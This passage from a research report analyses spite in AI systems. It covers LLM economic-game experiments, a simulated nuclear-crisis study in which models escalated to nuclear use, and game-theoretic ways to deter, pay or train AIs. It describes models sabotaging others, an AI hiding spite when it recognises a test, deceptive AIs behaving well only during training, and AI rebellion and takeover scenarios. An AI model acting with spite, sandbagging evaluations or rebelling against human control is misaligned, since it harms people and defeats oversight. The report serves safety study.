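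The models may instead have made these choices to gain an advantage. The instructions described the task as a 100-point evaluation, and Claude said it chose B partly because B gave it a modest lead in a competitive evaluation. A model that expects to be ranked has a selfish reason to lower its competitor's score. An envious model would also prefer B, since A leaves the other model ahead. In another payoff table, Mistral Small also reliably chose B. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call it cooperative, but they interpret the same choice by Claude and DeepSeek as a way of maximising relative advantage.

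In that second table, options B, C and D all put the model two points ahead. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe a Qwen model that switched from A to C after an aggressive move by its opponent, giving up four points to reduce its opponent's score by eight, which they call spite. But B would have given the model the same lead and three more points, while a model with a σ above 1 would have done better with D. No fixed spite weight makes C the single best choice (own calculation), so the model may have chosen badly.

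The study also asked models how much it would bother them if another model outperformed them. Their average ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 on a seven-point scale. A model gives up nothing by reporting a high rating, so these ratings do not measure what it would give up to harm a rival.

### Refusing offers and punishing cheats

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran six economic games 100 times with each of several models. In three of the games, a model could give up points to make another player lose some. The table shows the average lowest share of the money that models accepted in the ultimatum game, and how often they gave up points to punish a player who had not cooperated.

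| Model | Lowest share accepted | Punished a player who had let it down | Punished a player who had let someone else down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 7.6% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.9% | 79% | 100% |

If spite were the only motive, refusing offers below 10 percent would imply a σ of about 0.11, and DeepSeek-R1's threshold would imply about 0.28 (own calculation). Both are below the 0.43 implied for people who refuse offers under 30 percent.

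The models gained nothing by punishing, since each game lasted a single round. But they punished players who had broken a norm, and the games did not test whether they would also pay to harm a player who had behaved well. GPT-4o punished far more often as a bystander than as a victim. A vengeful player would likely punish more often as a victim, so GPT-4o was probably applying a rule about how to treat cheats.

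The second model in each pair (o1, Flash Thinking and R1) reasons at length before it answers. In the OpenAI and Google pairs, the reasoning model punished less, while the results for DeepSeek and Claude were mixed. o1 also cooperated in only 16 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 95 for GPT-4o. It gave up less than GPT-4o both to help others and to hurt them, as a player with a σ close to zero would. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 was withdrawing from social effort rather than attacking anyone.

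*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports behaviour that looks more like spite. Its agents contributed to a common fund and could then penalise one another, and some penalised the most generous contributors. People do this too, sometimes in retaliation for earlier penalties. But the models that did it most clearly were already doing it in the first round, before anyone could have provoked them. The correlation between penalties received in one round and penalties imposed in the next was also close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.12, so revenge does not explain the pattern. A stable preference does not explain it well either, because whether the agents targeted high or low contributors varied with the size of the model, and the pattern also changed a good deal with the wording of the task.

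*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measures sabotage, which resembles spite but can occur without it. Nine models made public promises in six games and could then break them. The study counts a broken promise as sabotage if it lowers both the model's own payoff and the group's total. In groups of five, average sabotage rates ranged from 3 percent for GPT-5 to 14 percent for DeepSeek-v3.2. Most cases came from two of the six games, and a model could commit sabotage by accident if it misjudged what the others would do. Because the group's total includes the model's own payoff, a broken promise can also count as sabotage when it harms nobody else. For example, if the model loses two points and the others gain one between them, the total still falls (own calculation).

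### Simulated nuclear crises

Players in a simulated war can do each other far more damage, although the damage is simulated too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The King's College London study consisted of 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose from a list of actions ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

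At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Three games reached strategic nuclear war. In two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of violence, but the simulation's random accidents raised it to the maximum. In the third, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war.

The design makes it hard to tell a wish to win from a wish to see the rival lose. Each side could gain territory only at the other's expense, and a lead of five points ended the game, so a selfish player would refuse to concede territory just as a spiteful one would. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests it was seeking advantage. In games against other models without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and never won. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. Even then, it tried to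 limit its strikes to military targets and avoid population centres, which a player that valued the enemy's suffering would have had no reason to do.

Gemini sounded more spiteful. It threatened to launch its missiles at the enemy's population centres and declared that "we either win together or perish together". But a threat is meant to make the other side back down, and Gemini was playing a leader whose profile listed bravado, a high tolerance for risk and a doctrine of massive retaliation. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, so the roles do not explain the differences between models. The roles could still explain the models' shared hostility, because both leaders were in a confrontation.

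Gemini's one deliberate choice of all-out war came in a scenario about the fear of a first strike, so fear could explain it as well as spite could. Summarizing the study in *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) adds that the models expressed little horror at the prospect of nuclear war, despite reminders of its consequences. Indifference would explain this at least as well as spite would.

### What a sound test must separate

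A harmful choice is evidence of spite only if the model had no other reason to make it. One DeepSeek transcript in *neuralFOMO* shows how several reasons can mix. The model chose an option that took three points from itself and four from the other model, partly as deterrence, to signal that it would not let itself be exploited. It also wrongly described the result, −3 against −4, as a one-point lead for the other model.

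A test of spite rules out deterrence as a motive only if the other player never learns who caused the harm and never meets the model again. It rules out a search for advantage only if the other player's score has no effect on the model's own reward or ranking. It rules out envy and revenge if the model is already ahead and the other player has done nothing to it.

Role-play is harder to exclude, because a language model always responds to some description of its situation, but researchers can at least vary that description. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using ten payoff scales and five languages. With no payoff above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not affect a player with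 a fixed σ, yet it changed how these models behaved. A spite weight measured at one scale and in one language may therefore not apply at other scales or in other languages.

Models also misread games. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently tried to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them when it played in Vietnamese with very small payoffs. A test can estimate how often such errors occur by adding an option that loses the model just as many points but harms nobody. If a model gives up points to harm another player in 10 percent of trials and gives up the same number harmlessly in 8 percent, only the difference of two percentage points is evidence of spite.

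A test should also vary how much the model must give up to cause harm, since a fixed σ limits what it will give up for a given amount of harm. *Outraged AI* (2025) uses a suitable design. A player called the dictator divides 30 points between itself and a receiver, and the model can give up between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero. Giving up 9 points requires a σ above one third if the dictator kept 27 points, and above 0.6 if it split the points equally (own calculation). A model that gave up 9 points only in the first case could be enforcing fairness, but doing so in both cases would be harder to explain without spite.

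### What the results say about more capable systems

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Some reasoning models punished less often, which might suggest that more capable systems will be closer to indifference. But this pattern did not hold for every developer, and later systems may have had more competitive training.

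The points in these games also have no obvious value to a language model. If a model does not care about its points, it gives up nothing it values by sacrificing them, and the ratio *c*/*h* is weak evidence of what it would sacrifice for a goal it did care about. A future AI with lasting goals might treat its own resources quite differently.

Such an AI might also recognise a test and hide its spite, because its developers would probably retrain a model they caught harming others for no gain. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, and that the failure rates Anthropic finds depend partly on how well its search for failures suits each model. A low measured rate of spite could therefore mean that the model is harmless, that it is hiding its spite, or that the search was poor. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* has moved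 from measuring conflict-prone traits towards understanding how they arise, and now puts more emphasis on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness.

Existing tests would also miss the very small spite weights that could determine how a victorious AI treats a defeated humanity. In *neuralFOMO*, a model had to give up at least an eighth of a point for each point of damage it did, so a model with a σ of 0.02 would have made the same choices as a purely selfish one (own calculation).

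## Reducing the damage through penalties, compensation and training

Governments deter theft and assault by making offenders worse off. This works less well on a spiteful offender, who will accept a loss if the victim loses too. Anyone trying to keep the peace between humans and AIs could punish attackers, compensate victims, pay AIs to cooperate, or try to train AIs to be less spiteful. The figures in this section were calculated for this report unless the text names a source.

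### Penalties, compensation and transfers

Klumpp and Mialon work out how large a penalty must be to stop a hateful player from attacking a rival that stays within the permitted limits. In terms of σ, their condition is

penalty ≥ attacker's gain + σ × victim's loss.

In the Salib–Goldstein table, a side that attacks a peaceful rival gains 2000 and the victim loses 3000. To deter the attack, the penalty must be at least 2000 + 3000σ, which is 2000 for a selfish side and 3500 for a side with a σ of 0.5. A successful attacker has only 5000, so if its σ is above 1, even losing everything won't deter it.

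Compensating the victim instead lowers the attacker's felt payoff by σ for each unit the victim receives. To deter the attack, the compensation must be at least 2000/σ + 3000, or 7000 at a σ of 0.5. No amount would deter a selfish attacker, because it does not care what the victim receives. As spite grows, the amount needed falls towards 3000, the victim's loss.

Klumpp and Mialon see something like this in the American civil rights movement. In 1961, police and mobs in several Southern cities attacked the Freedom Riders, black and white passengers travelling through the South in support of racial equality. National outrage led the Kennedy administration to negotiate their safety and eventually to support the wider struggle. Because violence brought its victims outside support, resentful opponents had a reason to hold back.

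In the conflict game with a σ of 0.5, compensation would leave the victim with 7000 instead of the 3000 it gets from peace, so the victim would have a reason to provoke an attack. Someone else would also have to provide the 7000, which is more than the two sides have between them at peace.

In a footnote, Klumpp and Mialon consider taking the money from the attacker and giving it to the victim. Each unit transferred lowers the attacker's felt payoff by 1 + σ, because the attacker loses one unit and its rival gains one. The transfer must therefore be at least (2000 + 3000σ)/(1 + σ), or about 2333 when σ is 0.5.

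| Attacker's σ | Penalty needed | Compensation needed | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | No amount is enough | 2000 |
| 0.25 | 2750 | 11,000 | 2200 |
| 0.5 | 3500 | 7000 | 2333 |
| 1 | 5000 | 5000 | 2500 |
| 2 | 8000 | 4000 | 2667 |

Spite weakens transfers least because it makes paying them more painful as well as making the attack more tempting. The transfer needed to deter an attack always lies between the attacker's gain of 2000 and the victim's loss of 3000. A court that made attackers repay the full 3000 would therefore deter a side with any spite weight, without knowing that weight. The victim would get back no more than it had lost, so it would have no reason to provoke an attack. Full repayment works here because the victim loses more than the attacker gains. If the attacker gained more than the victim lost, a selfish side would still attack and repay the loss.

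These amounts protect a side only if it holds back. If the court punished one-sided attacks but not mutual war, each side would still attack if it expected the other to, making this an assurance game. A penalty slightly above 3500 on every attack would make holding back dominant when σ is 0.5, but it would also punish self-defence.

### Threats of mutual destruction

Two sides without a court may rely on threats. Suppose each side promises to answer an attack by destroying *L* on both sides. The attacker would lose *L*, but it would value its rival's loss at σ*L*, so the threat deters it by only (1 − σ)*L*. To protect a peaceful side, *L* must be at least

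(2000 + 3000σ)/(1 − σ).

This is 2000 without spite, 7000 at a σ of 0.5 and 17,000 at a σ of 0.75. At a σ of 1, the threat has no effect, however large it is. Above 1, a larger threat makes attacking more attractive.

If retaliation hurts the two sides unequally, its deterrent effect is the attacker's loss minus σ times the defender's loss. Retaliation that hurts only the attacker works like an ordinary penalty. Humans would therefore deter a spiteful AI better by threatening to cut off its computing power than by threatening to destroy an electricity grid that both sides depend on.

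A threat must also be believable. A selfish defender gains nothing by retaliating once the damage is done, but a spiteful one will retaliate if its σ exceeds its own loss divided by the attacker's. Spite also makes an attacker harder to deter, because it counts part of the defender's loss as a gain. Suppose both sides have a σ of 0.5, and retaliation would reduce the defender's payoff by 1000 and the attacker's by 4000. The defender would carry out the threat, and its deterrent effect would be 4000 − 500 = 3500, just enough to prevent the attack.

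A side that cannot deter its enemy may try to strike first. Klumpp and Mialon use this reasoning to explain why the United States moved from deterrence towards prevention, including pre-emptive force, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Humans who thought an AI too spiteful to deter might likewise shut it down before it had done anything. If they had overestimated its spite, they would start a conflict that a threat could have prevented.

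### Who could enforce penalties against an AI

Klumpp and Mialon assume that society can impose costs on either player. A successful all-out attack would leave no court to do so. If humans deleted an AI, it could not receive damages unless someone had kept a copy. Courts could therefore act only after a failed attack or a limited one, such as theft or sabotage.

Suppose a failed attack does no damage, and a court can then take all of the 3000 that the attacker had at peace. A selfish side would attack only if its chance of success were above 60 percent. For a side with a σ of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 46 percent if the court keeps the money, and to about 56 percent if it gives the money to the intended victim. Courts could therefore deter moderately powerful AIs but not one that is almost sure to win.

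An AI that owns nothing cannot pay damages. The contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would give it something to lose. A third party could also hold part of an AI's earnings as a deposit and pay it to the victims of any attack. This would work only if the attacker could not seize the deposit and the holder did not share the attacker's goals, so another copy of the same AI would be a poor choice of holder.

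### Paying AIs to cooperate

Humans could also reward AIs for keeping the peace. In the Salib–Goldstein table, even selfish AIs would hold back only if humans gave them 2000 of the humans' 3000. AIs with a σ of 0.5 would demand 2333, leaving humans with 667, less than the 1000 they would get from mutual war.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes to make such payments affordable by training AIs to be cautious about resources. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount and had an even chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half the universe as its price for cooperating. Forethought, a research organisation, would instead train AIs to approximate the utility function

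*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1. A few hundred dollars are therefore worth almost as much to the AI as unlimited wealth.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, and that humans have a 51 percent chance of keeping their promise to pay. Forethought calculates that an offer of about $394 would be enough. If the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year, this equals a wage of about ten cents a day. Forethought recommends paying much more, partly to allow for errors in judging the AI's attitude to risk.

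No payment works if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs may think so. It hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal any unwanted goals and help make their successors safe.

The calculation assumes that the only benefit of a successful rebellion is the resources it brings. A spiteful AI would also value the humans' defeat. If it values that defeat at a fraction *s* of unlimited wealth, rebellion has an expected value of 0.5(1 + *s*), while cooperation is worth at most 0.51. If *s* is 0.01, the offer would have to rise to about 463 dollars. If *s* is 0.02 or more, no sum would be enough.

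Greater trust would help more than a larger offer. If the AI thought humans were 90 percent likely to pay, a deal would be possible for any *s* below 0.8. Forethought suggests several ways to build trust, including a record of reliable payment and a charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfil AIs' reasonable requests.

Spite would do less harm if the AI's caution about money also applied to human losses. If those losses counted as extra dollars in the same utility function, 394 dollars would still be enough, because the function levels off for both. But training an AI to be cautious about money may not make it cautious about harming people. Forethought describes a similar problem with paying AIs in points, since an AI might be cautious about points but still willing to gamble everything for another goal.

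Forethought thinks real resources avoid this problem because an AI can turn them into almost anything it wants, so its caution about resources must reflect its deeper goals. This argument is weaker for spite because developers would check what AIs bought and would not let them spend money on harming humans. An AI's choices between sums of money would therefore be poor evidence of how much it would risk to hurt people.

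Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, another 2026 proposal, would give the AI things it already wants that are easy to provide, without changing its attitude to risk. The main example is an AI that wants a high score from its training process. Developers could award the score in a calculation that never changes the model in use.

To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the reward until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two, then keep providing the reward as long as they did not catch the AI undermining their control. In a small trial with two runs, Claude Opus 4.6 reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one and said it had no such preferences in the other.

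According to Redwood Research, the plan could fail if the AI also wants things that are hard to provide, is confident that it can take over, or doesn't believe that developers will deliver what they promise. Redwood counts motives "to cause direct harm" among those that are hard to satisfy. General spite is one of these, since an AI with a fixed σ would always want humans to lose more. Satisfying its other wants could make matters worse. If an AI is 90 percent motivated by rewards that are easy to provide and 10 percent by an ambitious harmful goal, satisfying the first motive leaves it free to pursue the second. It would still be reluctant to get caught, because it would lose the rewards.

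Revenge should be easier to manage than general spite, because an AI that wants to harm only those who have wronged it may have no desire to harm people who treat it fairly. But if humans broke a promise to pay such an AI, it would lose its reason to cooperate and also have a reason to retaliate.

### Training AIs to be less spiteful

Macé and colleagues, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, would rather prevent spite than compensate for it. They propose changing how developers score AIs and the material used in training. The next table matches these changes to the ways an AI could become spiteful.

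| Source of spite | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Harming rivals improves a program's rank | Select on absolute score, not relative score |
| Rivals yield to a program known to be spiteful | Remove games like chicken |
| Zero-sum games equate winning with the rival's loss | Use other tasks that teach the same skills |
| The AI copies vengeful people | Filter the examples and instruct the people who provide them |
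| Training never tests excessive retaliation | Search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful responses |

The first change would not be enough by itself, because in chicken a reputation for spite raises a program's absolute score as well as its rank. Developers would also have to remove such games or stop programs from recognising each other's spite.

Macé and colleagues also suggest rewarding programs for benefiting others. This has no effect if developers still pick the highest scorer in each group. If each program receives its own points plus one fifth of everyone else's, its score is four fifths of its own points plus one fifth of the group's total. The total is the same for everyone in the group, so the ranking does not change. The reward can reduce spite only if developers also select on absolute score or compare programs from different groups.

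Replacing zero-sum games in training removes a bad influence and can also expose spite, because selfish and spiteful programs act alike in zero-sum games but can act differently in others. In the earlier assurance game, a program with a σ above 0.5 attacks a peaceful partner and gets 1500 instead of 3000, so selection on absolute score would work against it. A program with a σ of 0.3 would keep the peace with a partner it expected to do the same, and could survive selection. To remove small spite weights, training needs situations in which a program can do a lot of harm by giving up very little. If giving up one point takes 100 from another player, any program with a σ above 0.01 will give up the point and so reveal its spite.

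Macé and colleagues would keep some zero-sum contests for debate, a method of checking AI systems in which they argue against each other. They also want AIs to continue punishing uncooperative behaviour in some cases, because an AI that never retaliated could not deter anyone. Developers would therefore need to distinguish useful punishment from spite. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two rounds of retaliation were enough to deter an attack, so a filter could keep examples of brief retaliation and remove examples of endless retaliation. Developers are unlikely to adopt any of these changes that make AIs much less capable.

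### The exploitation objection

An AI without spite may be easier to exploit. An AI that shares human values could get worse terms from misaligned rivals that think it is less willing to fight.

How much AIs would lose by giving up spite depends on the game. In the earlier bargaining example, if AIs gave up a σ of 0.5, their share would fall only from 0.533 to 0.5 if the two sides met in the middle. In chicken, the loss could be much larger, since the AIs could no longer count on a selfish rival to yield.

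Macé and colleagues reply that rivals will probably react too little for this to matter much, because they may not know what shaped the AI's preferences or may already have committed to a strategy. Macé and colleagues also expect their proposals to matter most if alignment fails. In that case, the AI that became easier to exploit would be misaligned, and humans would have less reason to mind if it got worse terms. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

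The first reply is convincing when rivals know little about each other, and weaker when they can inspect each other's code or have a long record of each other's behaviour. But less spite also makes the AI itself less willing to start a war, whatever its rivals believe.

### Can developers shape a misaligned AI's preferences?

Macé and colleagues are not confident that their proposals would work on a misaligned AI. Developers would have to keep spite out of the AI even though they had failed to give it the goals they wanted.

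If an AI's final goals grow out of motives it acquires early in training, developers would have to predict correctly which early motives a training method produces and whether less spiteful ones lead to a less spiteful final goal. If early motives don't affect the final goals, developers could still influence those goals by choosing what to reward. But this would fail if training tended to produce deceptive AIs, which behave well only to protect their own goals. A deceptive AI could avoid spiteful acts throughout training and still be spiteful.

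Macé and colleagues continue to work on spite because current knowledge does not rule out success, and because some of the changes may be cheap and easy for developers to accept. They would reconsider if, for example, researchers found that even after long training with other agents, neural networks do not learn motives that depend on whether others get what they want, because there might then be little spite to prevent.

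They published these proposals in 2023 without testing them, and left the design of tests to future work. Later experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether the proposals would work. The *neuralFOMO* experiments measured what models would give up to lower a rival's score, but did not compare training methods. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses further training to steer models' choices in economic games towards rational and moral preferences, but does not specifically target spite. In the same paper's tests of GPT-4o, raising the stated value of a point from 50 to 5000 dollars hardly changed the model's average choices in the prisoner's dilemma, but in one trust game the frequency of one choice rose from 66 to 92 percent.

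The results for risk aversion are more encouraging. Forethought cites an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make cautious choices from only 32 examples. In Forethought's own early experiments, models learned caution with small sums, and it carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. Developers might therefore be able to teach an AI a simple preference before it is capable of deception. But these experiments concerned gambles over resources, and a willingness to harm others may not respond to training in the same way.

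Researchers could test the first of the proposed changes directly by training two copies of a model on the same games, one on relative scores and the other on absolute scores. They would then test both for spite under the conditions described in the previous section. If the copy trained on relative scores more often gave up some of its own payoff to harm another player, that would support the change.
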